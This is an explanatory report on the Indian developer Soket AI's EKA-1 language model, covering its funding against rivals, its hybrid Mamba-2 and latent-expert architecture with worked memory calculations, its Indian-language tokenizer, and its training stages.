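The trillion-parameter model, which Soket hopes to attempt in the second half of 2027, would be much harder to train. At the current efficiency, training even the sparser version on the current GPUs would take until at least September 2028. Tripling the efficiency would shorten the run to less than five months. Otherwise Soket would need several times as many GPUs, which may be one reason it is trying to raise more than $200 million.

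That sum would easily cover the final run of the sparser model, but it might not also cover experiments, data and reinforcement learning, which usually become more expensive as models grow. Losing half of the sparser trillion-parameter run would waste $8 million to $16 million of computing, compared with less than $1 million if half of EKA-1's run had been lost.

### How does Soket's funding compare with its rivals'?

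Sarvam AI, Soket's closest Indian rival, has raised far more private money. In June 2026 it raised $234 million, the first part of a planned $300 million round that valued the company at $1.5 billion, according to VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026). The $234 million is almost nine times Soket's whole round and about 39 times the private portion of that round.

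Sarvam also has customers, and its revenue rose to ₹45 crore (about $5 million) in the year to March 2026, from ₹1.5 crore a year earlier. Its focus is much the same as Soket's. Sarvam plans to spend part of the new money on a model for coding, cybersecurity and work as an agent, and it lists banking and insurance among its main markets.

HCL Technologies, a large Indian IT services company, led Sarvam's round with about $150 million and will develop language models with it for clients around the world, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Pennant plays a similar role for Soket on a much smaller scale. VCCircle reported that HCL disclosed buying 10.46% of the company that operates Sarvam, so outsiders know much more about that deal than about Soket's.

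Gnani.ai, the voice AI company that the Mission chose at the same time as Soket, has also raised private funding, which makes Soket's look less unusual. Outlook Business's *Gnani.Ai Raises $10 Mn in First Tranche of Funding Round* reported that the company had raised $10 million from investors led by Aavishkaar Capital, with more to follow. Gnani.ai had recently launched a voice model with 5 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as EKA-1.

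The leading American laboratories have much larger budgets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is 3,000 times as much as Soket's round.

### Can a small budget be enough?

Supporters of India's approach argue that clever design can replace a lot of spending. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, made this case in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed a strong model that it said was cheap to train. He said that "algorithmic efficiency matters a lot" and could deliver a model faster and at much lower cost (Agrawal, 2025, *Centre to support Indian AI models*). *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reported that several Indian AI leaders have also named DeepSeek as an inspiration.

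EKA-1 gives this argument some support. Its final training run used about $1 million of computing. In Soket's own tests, the model beat seven open models of similar size on one set of programming problems but trailed most of them in mathematics. CFi.CN reported that it takes up 25 gigabytes and can run on a MacBook with an M3 chip. A lender extracting salary payments from a bank statement doesn't need a model that can also do original research in mathematics. If a small model does this task accurately, a larger one mostly adds to the running cost.

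But India's model builders have far less money than their competitors. US AI start-ups raised $97 billion in venture funding in 2024, while Indian ones raised $780.5 million, less than a hundredth as much, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. Early in 2026, when Sarvam had raised just over $50 million, ThePrint called its funding and valuation tiny beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Outlook Business reported a warning from the research firm Bernstein that global technology companies could sideline India's efforts.

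Besides a large training run, a laboratory's money pays for experiments to find better designs, more reinforcement learning and the staff to do both. A small company can copy published methods, but it will usually be behind, and some of the best methods stay secret. A trillion parameters alone would therefore not make Soket's model one of the best in the world.

Large companies also compete with Soket in small models. The seven models in Soket's comparison include OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, both of which lenders can download. OpenAI and Google can draw on research for their much larger models and don't need to make money from the small ones. Soket's low training cost is little advantage against rivals that give their models away, so it has to offer something else, such as better handling of Indian languages or help in adapting the model to lending.

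Soket's funds therefore look sufficient for EKA-1 and perhaps for the 120-billion-parameter model, but far too small to keep up with the leading laboratories. That matters less to Bajaj Finance than to the government. A cheap model that reads loan files well can justify a lender's investment, but the government also wants India to depend less on foreign AI for the most demanding work.

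## How does EKA-1 work?

EKA-1 processes each token in 52 layers of three kinds. It has 23 Mamba-2 layers, which keep a compact running summary of the text, and 23 Latent Mixture-of-Experts layers, which hold most of the parameters but use only a few of them for each token. The other 6 layers use Multi-Latent Attention and can retrieve details from individual earlier tokens. Soket AI reports that the model needs about 0.26 GiB of memory to keep track of a 65,536-token text (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes). A conventional model of similar size can need 6 GiB or more.

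### From a token to numbers and back

Suppose a collections agent has a borrower's file of 40,000 tokens. The file starts with the loan agreement, which contains the account number, followed by two years of bank statements. The model is writing a payment reminder. It has written "your loan account number is" and must now produce the number.

It starts from the latest token, "is". A table in the model holds a list of numbers, or vector, for each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the software looks up the vector for "is". The length of the vector is the model's width. At first the vector carries information only about the word itself. Each layer then calculates an update and adds it:

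new vector = old vector + layer(old vector)

After 52 updates, the vector should contain enough information to predict the next token. The model compares it with an entry for every token in the vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities. In this example, the first digits of the borrower's account number should get the highest probability.

The expert layers process only the current token's vector. The Mamba-2 and attention layers bring in information from earlier in the text, so the account number has to come through one of them.

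### Why is ordinary attention expensive?

Most language models since 2017 have used a design called the Transformer, which brings in earlier information through attention. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. The key is like the label on a folder, the value is like the folder's contents, and the query is like a search term. The layer compares the current token's query, q, with the key kᵢ of every token so far:

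scoreᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. The number of entries in each key is d, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

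If the first token of the account number gets a weight of 0.98, the output is almost exactly that token's value. Attention can therefore copy a detail from 40,000 tokens back as well as from the previous line. Each layer runs several of these searches, called heads, in parallel.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text continues, so the software saves them in a key–value cache instead of calculating them again. The cache grows with every token, and the model reads all of it to produce each new token. Writing 20,000 tokens therefore takes about four times as much cache reading as writing 10,000, because there are twice as many tokens and the cache is, on average, twice as large.

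This is a particular problem for agents, whose text includes documents, tool results and their own reasoning. Soket says this text can easily reach tens of thousands of tokens. A harness may also have the model attempt the same task several times and check each attempt, which multiplies the total.

For example, consider a hypothetical model with 48 ordinary attention layers, each storing 2,048 values per token at two bytes per value. For one text of 65,536 tokens, its cache takes up

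48 × 2,048 × 65,536 × 2 bytes = 12 GiB.

An Nvidia H100 has about 80 GiB of memory and can read roughly 3.35 trillion bytes per second. By the end of the text, just reading this cache would take nearly 4 milliseconds per new token. The caches for a handful of such texts would fill the chip's memory, even without the model.

### How does Mamba-2 summarise the text?

A Mamba-2 layer stores nothing for individual tokens. It keeps one table of numbers per head, called the state, and updates it as each token arrives. Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced the design in 2024. In simplified notation, each head calculates

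Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜ · Sₜ

Here xₜ is the new information from token t, Sₜ is the state after that token and yₜ is the output. The number aₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains. The list bₜ determines where the new information goes in the table, and cₜ determines which parts of the table contribute to the output. The layer calculates aₜ, bₜ and cₜ from the current token, so it can treat an important word differently from filler.

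Suppose the state is a single number, the word "overdue" adds 1 to it, and later words add nothing. If a is 0.9 for every later word, 0.35 is left after ten words and almost nothing after a hundred. If a is 0.999, 0.90 is left after a hundred words and 0.37 after a thousand. In training, the layer can learn to keep a close to 1 through a long list of transactions and to lower it when a different borrower's file begins.

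States in real models are much larger. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on an open model of the same name, describes Mamba-2 layers with 64 heads each, where every head has a table of 128 by 64 numbers. That is 524,288 numbers per layer, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. The work per token also stays the same, so doubling the length of the text doubles the work in these layers rather than quadrupling it.

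### How does the model choose its experts?

After a Mamba-2 or attention layer brings in information from the text, an expert layer processes it. Each expert is a small network with its own parameters. EKA-1 has 128 experts in each expert layer, and a router selects 6 of them for each token, which allows about 5.4 billion combinations per layer. Training determines which tokens an expert handles, so an expert rarely corresponds to a subject such as law or arithmetic, despite the name.

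In an ordinary mixture of experts, each expert works on the full vector. In the latent version, the layer first compresses the vector, and "latent" refers to this compressed form. EKA-1 compresses it to half the model's width. Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, introduced the method at Nvidia. Leaving out some details, and with six experts selected, their formula is

p = softmax(Rx)

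output = U(p₁E₁(Dx) + … + p₆E₆(Dx))

The router's table, R, produces a score for each of the 128 experts from the token's vector x, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The sum covers only the six experts with the highest weights. D compresses the vector, each E is an expert, and U expands the combined result to full width. The router uses the full vector, so compression doesn't reduce the information available for choosing experts.

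Six of 128 is less than 5%, but about 14% of EKA-1's parameters are active for each token (3.6 billion of 26.3 billion). Every token also goes through all the Mamba-2 and attention layers, which have no experts to skip. If the experts hold E billion parameters and the rest of the model holds 26.3 − E, the active total is

(6/128)E + (26.3 − E) = 3.6,

which gives E ≈ 23.8. On this estimate, the experts hold about nine tenths of the model, and each token uses about 1.1 billion of their parameters plus 2.5 billion elsewhere.

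The router could send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others with little training. Developers often prevent this by penalizing uneven use in the training objective, but the penalty can interfere with learning to predict text. Soket balances the experts without such a penalty. One established way to do this is to slightly raise the selection scores of underused experts and lower those of overused ones.

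Using few experts saves computation but not storage. The model may use any of the 128 experts for the next token, so all 26.3 billion parameters have to be available. At two bytes each, they take up about 49 GiB. The 25-gigabyte version that CFi.CN described must therefore use about one byte per parameter, which saves space but may reduce accuracy.

The compressed vectors help when a server handles many requests at once. If 100 requests each use six experts chosen at random, they use about 99% of the experts in a layer, so the processor has to read nearly all of them from memory. If an expert's inner width stays the same, halving the width of its input and output halves the amount to read. On servers that spread the experts over several GPUs, it also halves the data the GPUs exchange.

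The speed gain is smaller than the compression suggests, because compressing and expanding the vector also takes computation. *Think Smart About Sparse Compute*, a shorter article on the method by Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, estimates that these steps add about 9% to the computation of a trillion-parameter model.

Nvidia's tests suggest that the method can also improve accuracy. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a paper on the company's model family, compares two models, each with about 73 billion parameters (8 billion active) and trained on a trillion tokens. The latent version scored 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, while the ordinary version scored 48.3%. On programming tests, the latent version scored 55.1% and the ordinary version 52.0%.

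But Nvidia compressed the vector to a quarter of its width and used the savings to add experts, raising the total from 128 to 512 and the number active from 6 to 22. When Elango and colleagues compressed a smaller model by the same factor without adding experts, its predictions became worse. EKA-1 compresses the vector less but has only 128 experts, so it may not see the same gains as Nvidia's model.

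### How does latent attention save memory?

EKA-1's six attention layers work much like ordinary ones, except that they store a compressed vector for each token instead of its keys and values. DeepSeek introduced this method, usually known as multi-head latent attention, in 2024. For each token, the layer calculates

ℓₜ = Lxₜ

and stores ℓₜ, which in EKA-1 has 320 values. It can recover a key and a value for each head by multiplying by two further tables:

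kₜ = Kℓₜ and vₜ = Vℓₜ

All the heads share 320 stored values, while an ordinary layer stores separate keys and values for different heads. The compression limits how much the heads' keys and values can differ, but the model learns L, K and V together in training, so it can keep the information most useful for prediction.

The software doesn't even have to rebuild every old key to compare it with a query, because

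q · (Kℓᵢ) = (Kᵀq) · ℓᵢ,

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The software can transform the query once and compare the result directly with all the stored vectors. These comparisons are longer, since each covers hundreds of values where an ordinary key often has 128. Latent attention therefore does extra arithmetic to avoid reading memory, which is usually a good trade when a GPU produces long texts.

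EKA-1's attention layers use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens. The shortcut above does not work if this rotation comes between K and ℓ. DeepSeek's original design solves this by storing 64 values for position alongside 512 for content. EKA-1's 320 values may be divided similarly, with 64 for position and 256 for content.

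### How does this add up to 0.26 GiB?

EKA-1's attention cache for 65,536 tokens, at two bytes per value, takes up

320 × 6 × 65,536 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.23 GiB.

The Mamba-2 state accounts for the rest. If EKA-1's Mamba-2 layers are the same size as those in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the 23 layers need

524,288 × 23 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.02 GiB.

The unrounded total is 0.257 GiB, which matches the 0.26 GiB that Soket reports. Storing the state at four bytes per number would bring the total to 0.28 GiB, so Soket probably assumed two bytes.

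Two changes account for most of the saving. Reducing the number of attention layers from 48 to 6 cuts the hypothetical model's cache by a factor of 8, and storing 320 values instead of 2,048 cuts it by another factor of 6.4. Together they make the cache about 51 times smaller. However, the hypothetical model stores a lot for its size. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of model designs, lists a research model with 30.4 billion parameters and 48 attention layers that stores half as much per token. The table compares only the attention caches, not any Mamba-2 state.

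| Model | Attention layers | Values stored per token in each | Cache at 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical ordinary model | 48 | 2,048 | 12 GiB |
| Research model listed by Raschka | 48 | 1,024 | 6 GiB |
| Hypothetical model with 6 ordinary attention layers | 6 | 2,048 | 1.5 GiB |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 6 | 512 | 0.38 GiB |
| EKA-1 | 6 | 320 | 0.23 GiB |

For a lender, this affects how many files one machine can handle at once. EKA-1's parameters leave about 31 GiB free on an H100, which is enough for roughly a hundred texts of 65,536 tokens, with a little left for other working memory. If each text needed 12 GiB, only two would fit.

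The advantage is smaller for short texts. The Mamba-2 state takes up its full 23 MiB (about 0.02 GiB) from the first token, which is as much as EKA-1's attention cache needs for about 6,300 tokens. Raschka notes that in Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger Nvidia model, the state can take up more memory than the cache at lengths of up to 64,000 tokens. This is partly because Nvidia stored the state at higher precision. A lender that only wanted to classify one-page letters would gain little from EKA-1's small cache.

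EKA-1's cache still grows, but more slowly. In Soket's own measurements, the time per output token rose 23% as the generated text grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

### What does the model lose with so few attention layers?

The main loss is exact recall. A Mamba-2 state can keep the fact that a borrower has missed several payments, but not every digit of every transaction in a long statement, because more information has to share the same space as the text grows. At 65,536 tokens, the states of all 23 layers together hold 184 numbers per token, while the six attention layers store 1,920 per token.

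Getting the account number right in the payment reminder therefore depends heavily on those six layers. One of them has to give a high weight to the right place in the agreement, 40,000 tokens back, rather than to one of the hundreds of similar numbers in the bank statements. A model with 48 attention layers has many more chances to do this.

Some questions also need several searches in a row. To find a guarantor's income, a model may have to find the borrower's name, then the guarantor's name, then the income. Each search depends on the previous result, so a model with few attention layers is less able to complete them all while producing a single token. It can partly compensate by writing down each intermediate result, although that uses more tokens.

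It is harder to say how much this reduces accuracy in practice. Nvidia reports that hybrid models, which mix attention with layers such as Mamba-2, match or exceed standard Transformers in accuracy. It also tested Nemotron 3 Nano on RULER, a benchmark that involves finding and combining information in long texts. The model beat GPT-OSS-20B and a version of Qwen3-30B, two open models that use attention throughout. These comparisons show that six attention layers can be enough for good retrieval, but they don't isolate the effect of removing the others, because the models also differed in their training data and methods.

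Such a model can still lose accuracy on longer inputs. Before fine-tuning, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 74.5 on the long-context benchmark RULER at 128,000 tokens, 66.0 at 512,000 and 54.2 at a million, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*. Nvidia had trained it on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, while Soket trained EKA-1 on texts of up to 64,000. EKA-1's ability to find details in the longest inputs it accepts therefore needs a separate test. A lender could test this by placing a known account number at different points in long files and counting how often the model copies it correctly.

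The harness can also reduce the risk by finding the account number with an ordinary database query and putting the result at the end of the text, so that the model has to copy it from only a few tokens back. This would be a sensible precaution with any language model, since even one with full attention can copy the wrong number.

### Where did the design come from?

Soket says that others had already studied each component, and that its contribution was to combine them, tune the combined design and pair it with data and a tokenizer for Indian languages, code and mathematics. The main ideas came from research in several countries. Dao and Gu, who developed Mamba-2, worked at American universities. DeepSeek contributed latent attention and the practice of using many small experts, and Nvidia researchers published the latent version of the expert layer in January 2026.

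Other developers had already made similar combinations. The Chinese company Moonshot combined the same three general ideas in Kimi K3, which Raschka dates to July 2026, more than three months before MeitY unveiled EKA-1. Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as EKA-1, with 69 layers that have a fixed-size state, 24 layers of latent attention, and 896 latent experts, of which it uses 16 for each token. Its fixed-size layers use a different method from EKA-1's, Kimi Delta Attention, so EKA-1's exact combination may still be new.

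EKA-1's closest relative is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025. According to Nvidia's *Model Overview*, it has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 expert layers and 6 attention layers, the same numbers as EKA-1. Nemotron 3 Nano also selects 6 of 128 experts.

| Feature | EKA-1 | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, expert and attention layers | 23, 23 and 6 | 23, 23 and 6 |
| Experts selected per token | 6 of 128 | 6 of 128 |
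| Width at which the experts work | Half the model's width | Full width |
| Attention method | Multi-latent | Grouped-query |
| Values stored per token in each attention layer | 320 | 512 |
| Position information in attention layers | Rotary embeddings | None |
| Trained to predict several tokens at once | Yes | No |
| Total parameters | 26.3 billion | 31.6 billion |
| Active parameters | About 3.6 billion | 3.2 billion, or 3.6 billion with embeddings |
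| Longest text | 64,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Grouped-query attention, which Nano uses, saves memory by letting several heads share the same keys and values. Nano has 32 query heads but only 2 key heads and 2 value heads, each with 128 entries, which gives the 512 values in the table. EKA-1's latent attention stores 37.5% fewer. Nano's attention layers add no position information because its Mamba-2 layers process tokens in order and already carry some. According to Nvidia, leaving out rotary embeddings makes it easier to extend a model to longer texts.

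Soket probably started from Nvidia's published layout and changed the attention and expert layers, since so many identical numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence. The memory calculation also supports this, because Nano's Mamba-2 dimensions reproduce Soket's reported total.

Soket must have done more than halve the width of the experts' input. Each of Nano's experts has two tables of 2,688 by 1,856 numbers, or about 10 million parameters, so an otherwise identical expert working at half the width would have about 5 million. EKA-1's experts have about 8 million each, based on an estimated 23.8 billion expert parameters divided among 23 × 128 experts. Soket may, for example, have also changed the experts' inner width or the width of the whole model. It seems to have used part of the saving to make the experts larger, whereas Nvidia's larger models use more experts.

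### Does a shared layout mean shared weights?

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what they calculate and in what order, while its weights come from training. Two developers can train the same architecture from random weights and get models that have different knowledge and make different mistakes. Raschka lists a German-English model whose developers used Nano's architecture unchanged and trained it on 26.68 trillion tokens they selected themselves.

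Much of Nano would not fit into EKA-1, because the latent attention and half-width experts need tables of different shapes and the larger vocabulary needs a different set of token vectors. Nano's Mamba-2 layers could fit if the two models have the same width. But Soket reports that it pretrained EKA-1 on 6.5 trillion tokens, and nothing in the shared layout contradicts that. Both companies have published their weights, so anyone can compare the Mamba-2 layers number by number.

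The Indian part of EKA-1 is therefore mainly its trained weights, its tokenizer and the work of adapting a largely foreign design. Using published research was a reasonable choice for such a small team, because Soket could rely on a layout that Nvidia had already trained successfully and spend its limited computing time on the changes it cared about.

However, competitors can use the same research. Nvidia has kept the hybrid design in its newer models, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an additional training stage for Indian languages. Nvidia generated nearly 3 trillion tokens of text in 22 languages for that stage. Any lasting advantage EKA-1 has with Indian languages will have to come from Soket's data, tokenizer and training.

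## How was EKA-1 trained, and which languages does it cover?

Soket trained EKA-1 on text in 39 natural languages and 100 programming languages. It first built a tokenizer that splits text in Indian languages into fewer pieces than other open tokenizers do. It then pretrained the model on 6.5 trillion tokens of short texts, trained it further on longer ones and fine-tuned it on example answers. Soket published the weights before finishing reinforcement learning.

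### Why do Indian languages take so many tokens?

The usual measure of a tokenizer is its fertility, the average number of tokens it produces per word. At a fertility of 1.5, a 1,000-word letter becomes 1,500 tokens. With a lower fertility, the letter takes less compute to process and leaves more room for other text in the model's context window.

Part of the problem is how computers store text. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes up one byte, while a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes up three. The Hindi phrase किस्त बाकी है (*kist baaki hai*), "the instalment is outstanding", has three words and 11 characters, including the vowel signs, which computers store separately. With the two spaces, it takes up 35 bytes.

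The number of tokens then depends on which pieces are in the tokenizer's vocabulary:

| Longest pieces available | Tokens for the phrase | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Single bytes | 35 | 11.7 |
| Single characters | 13 | 4.3 |
| Whole words, with the space before them | 3 | 1.0 |

Many tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, adds it as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, pairs such as "th" become tokens early, and whole English words soon follow. Few Hindi words become tokens, so the tokenizer has to split most of them into characters or bytes.

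A larger vocabulary does not always help. Many tokenizers first cut text into words by a fixed rule, and no token can cross a cut. Some of these rules define a word as an unbroken run of letters, but Unicode, the standard list of characters, classes Indian vowel signs as marks rather than letters. Such a rule splits किस्त into at least three pieces, whatever the vocabulary size. The model page *arkios 1b base* reports 1.69 tokens per word for a small model that handles Nepali (also written in Devanagari), using a rule that counts marks as part of the word.

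### How did Soket choose its tokenizer?

Soket AI trained more than 200 candidate tokenizers and compared their fertility on held-out text covering Indian languages, English, other regional languages, code and mathematics. The chosen tokenizer has about 256,000 entries, nearly four times the 69,632 that Analytics India Magazine reported for Pragna-1B. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1* describes an earlier Indian model whose tokenizer had 68,096 entries.

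Soket trained EKA-1's tokenizer on all the languages, code and mathematics together, whereas it had made Pragna's by merging separate tokenizers for each language. A developer can keep English from dominating such a mixed sample by adding more Tamil or Odia text, and can find which balance works by testing many candidate tokenizers.

EKA-1's tokenizer uses the unigram method instead of byte-pair encoding. Unigram training starts with many more candidate pieces than it will keep, estimates each one's probability, and repeatedly discards those least useful for representing the sample text. To split a new word, the tokenizer multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible split and chooses the split with the highest result. Suppose बाकी has a probability of 1 in 50,000, बा of 1 in 2,000 and की of 1 in 500. Splitting the word into बा and की gives a probability of 1 in a million, so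 the tokenizer keeps the word whole.

A large vocabulary takes up space in the model. If EKA-1's token vectors are as long as Nemotron 3 Nano's, with 2,688 numbers each, the table that holds them has

256,000 × 2,688 ≈ 690 million parameters.

On the same assumption, comparing the final vector with the whole vocabulary takes about as much arithmetic as using a fifth of the model's active parameters. The model also does this arithmetic for English users, who rarely need the entries for Indian languages.

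### How much does the tokenizer save?

On the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, Soket AI reports 69% fewer tokens than Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 5% fewer than Sarvam-105B, a larger model from Soket's Indian rival. Text that takes 100 tokens in Qwen3 therefore takes about 31 in EKA-1, and the same context holds

100 / 31 ≈ 3.2

times as much text. EKA-1's limit of 65,536 tokens is enough for an Indian-language file that Qwen3's tokenizer would split into about 211,000. If both models cost the same per token, EKA-1 would read the file for less than a third of the price.

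The gain in speed may be smaller. *IndicSuperTokenizer* (2025) describes a tokenizer with 39.5% lower fertility than that of Meta's Llama 4, averaged over English, Indian languages and code. A model processing the same number of tokens per second would therefore process 65% more text, but the researchers measured a 44% gain.

Soket's tokenizer fits only about 5% more text into the same context than Sarvam's, which is too small a lead to decide a lender's choice. Other developers may already have overtaken it. *indictok-256k*, by a developer who publishes as vivekvar, claims to beat Sarvam's tokenizer by 14% with a vocabulary the same size as Soket's. That figure is an average across all 22 scheduled languages, so it is not directly comparable with Soket's figure for ten, but it suggests that one person can match this part of Soket's work. However, competitors can't simply put a better tokenizer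 into a finished model, because the model would have to learn new vectors for the new tokens.

The token saving also applies only to Indian-language text. EKA-1 uses the fewest tokens of the tested models for mathematics, but about 3% more than the best model for English and 5% more for code. A lender whose files consist of English contracts and bank statements would save no tokens. Many borrowers also write Hindi in Latin letters, as in "kist baaki hai". The vocabulary entries for Devanagari don't help with that text, so a lender would need to measure token use for such messages separately.

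### What did the model learn from, and in what order?

Soket collected 13 trillion tokens from web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing, books and synthetic text. It set a separate filtering threshold for each language. Discarding nine tenths of the English web still leaves plenty of text, but the same cut in Maithili or Bodo might leave almost nothing.

The model then went through these stages:

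| Stage | Material | Longest text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5 trillion tokens from the corpus | 4K |
| Mid-training, in two stages | More long documents, whole code projects and reasoning | Up to 64K |
| SFT, in three stages | Example answers | 4K, 16K, then 64K |
| RL | Scored attempts at tasks | Unfinished at release |

Here 4K means 4,096 tokens and 64K means 65,536. Webindia123 reported a total of 7.5 trillion training tokens, a trillion more than Soket reports for pretraining. Mid-training probably accounts for most of the difference, because sets of example answers are usually far smaller.

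Pretraining on short texts saves computation. An attention layer makes about 2,000 comparisons per token on average in a 4K text and about 33,000 in a 64K text. EKA-1 has only six attention layers, so it saves less than an ordinary model would. Most documents are short anyway, but a model trained only on 4K texts is never trained to connect the first page of a 40,000-token loan file with the last.

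Mid-training fixes this with longer material, but the attention layers also need an adjustment. Their rotary embeddings rotate some pairs of numbers quickly and others slowly. A slow pair that turns through a tenth of a circle over 4K tokens would turn through 1.6 circles over 64K, reaching angles that never occurred in pretraining. YaRN, the method Soket used during fine-tuning, slows these pairs down so that their angles stay within the range used in pretraining. It leaves the fast pairs mostly unchanged because they help the model track the order of nearby words. The Mamba-2 layers don't need this change because they have no rotary embeddings.

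Soket then went back to 4K to start fine-tuning, probably because most example answers are short and take little compute to train on, and later moved to 16K and 64K. Soket reports that the model's prediction error fell smoothly throughout, so the longer texts did not destabilize the training.

### What problems do the training methods solve?

Soket adopted four published methods to reduce wasted computation, make training less likely to break down suddenly, and help the model learn more from each token.

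**Muon and AdamW** are optimisers, rules for how far to change each parameter after a batch of text. For each table of parameters, the training software calculates a gradient, a table of the same shape that gives the direction of improvement. AdamW, the standard optimiser, sets each parameter's step size separately, based on its recent gradients. But a few strong patterns often dominate the gradient of a whole table, so the model learns the weaker patterns slowly.

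Muon evens them out. Any table M can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V describe the patterns and Σ contains their strengths. Muon averages the recent gradients to get M, then changes the parameters by a multiple of UVᵀ, which leaves out the strengths. If one pattern has a strength of 100 and another of 1, Muon takes an equal step for both. In practice it approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. The method works only on tables, so Soket used AdamW for the remaining parameters, such as lists of scaling factors.

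**QK-Clip.** The scores that compare queries with keys can grow very large during training, and Muon can make this worse. Because softmax turns scores into weights exponentially, a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. At that point the layer looks at almost nothing else, and small changes to the parameters can cause large jumps in the output. QK-Clip checks the highest score, S, after each training step. If S exceeds a limit τ, it multiplies the tables that produce the queries and keys by

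√(τ/S).

If the limit is 100 and the highest score is 400, for instance, it halves both tables, which brings the score down to 100. The Chinese company Moonshot introduced the method in 2025. Soket combined it with QK-LayerNorm, which rescales the queries and keys themselves before the layer compares them.

**Expert balancing without an extra loss.** Each of the 128 experts in a layer should handle about 6/128, or 4.7%, of the tokens. Instead of penalising uneven use, the software can give each expert i an adjustment bᵢ and select the six experts with the highest values of

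sᵢ + bᵢ,

where sᵢ is the router's score. If an expert handles 10% of the tokens, the software lowers its adjustment slightly after the batch, and if it handles 1%, the software raises it. The adjustment affects only which experts the layer selects. The original scores still decide how much each selected expert contributes, so balancing interferes less with prediction.

Soket trained EKA-1 with **multi-token prediction**, in which the model predicts tokens further ahead as well as the next one. This gives it more to learn from the same text and rewards it for preparing for later tokens. The extra predictions can also speed up a finished model, which can guess the token after next and check that guess while producing the following one. If 80% of the guesses are right, each pass through the model yields 1.8 tokens on average instead of one. Raschka's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE* lists multi-token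 prediction among the reasons for that model's efficiency.

Other developers of sparse models use much the same methods. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models trained with Muon. One has 26 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, making it almost the same size as EKA-1. The developers devised their own version of the balancing adjustments for the largest model. Soket's choices were therefore sensible and fairly conventional, and they lowered the risk that a small team would lose an expensive training run.

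### What does the missing reinforcement learning mean?

Soket AI is withholding EKA-1's safety and agent results until this stage is complete. Until then, lenders have no figures from the developer on how often the model completes long tasks with tools, or how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it.

Lenders that start early may also have to repeat some work. If Pennant fine-tunes the December weights on loan documents and Soket later releases a version trained with reinforcement learning, Pennant can't count on its changes working in the new model. It would probably have to fine-tune and test again. The tests and prepared documents would still be useful, so they are safer to build first.

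### How many languages does EKA-1 cover?

The most reliable count is still the 39 natural languages in the technical report. The larger figure in Soket's press release includes programming languages. Evertiq summarises it as "over 100 languages, including Indian, global and programming languages". The AIKosh page for Soket AI's *EKA Pretraining Indic Corpus v1* (2025) links to a description of EKA-1 that gives the figure as "100+ languages" without a breakdown.

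The official statement carried by IANS implies that the 39 languages include English and all 22 scheduled languages, which would leave 16 others. This is consistent with CFi.CN's report that Soket prioritized the 22 Indian languages and several from the "Global South" (broadly, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

A model may write a language poorly even if its training text includes that language. The scheduled languages range from Hindi, with more than 500 million native speakers in the 2011 census, to Bodo, with about 1.5 million, and the supply of text varies even more. Soket's published tokenizer comparison covers the ten most widely spoken, which are the mother tongues of about nine in ten Indians and so would cover most of a national lender's customers. A lender in a Bodo- or Santali-speaking district should have a native speaker check the model's letters before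 borrowers receive them.

### How much of the training text is Indian?

In its summary of the corpus, Soket AI does not say what percentage of the text is in Indian languages, what percentage is synthetic, or which models generated the synthetic text. Other figures help show which percentages are plausible.

Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan said existing models had less than 1% Indian data, Business Standard reported in November 2025. Sarvam planned to train on more than 17 trillion tokens, of which 17% to 20%, or roughly 3 trillion, would come from Indian data. The same percentages of EKA-1's pretraining data would be 1.1 trillion to 1.3 trillion tokens.

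That is far more than the Indian-language text that Soket has published. Its public corpus, which it built with IIT Gandhinagar, takes up 458 gigabytes and includes some English. A Hindi word and its space take up about 15 bytes, so at 1.5 tokens per word the corpus would contain about

458 billion / 10 ≈ 46 billion tokens.

This is 0.7% of the 6.5 trillion used in pretraining. Soket AI presented the corpus as material for its 120-billion-parameter model, and it may have collected much more for EKA-1. But reaching even 17% would have required about 24 times as much Indian text, or repeating the same text during training.

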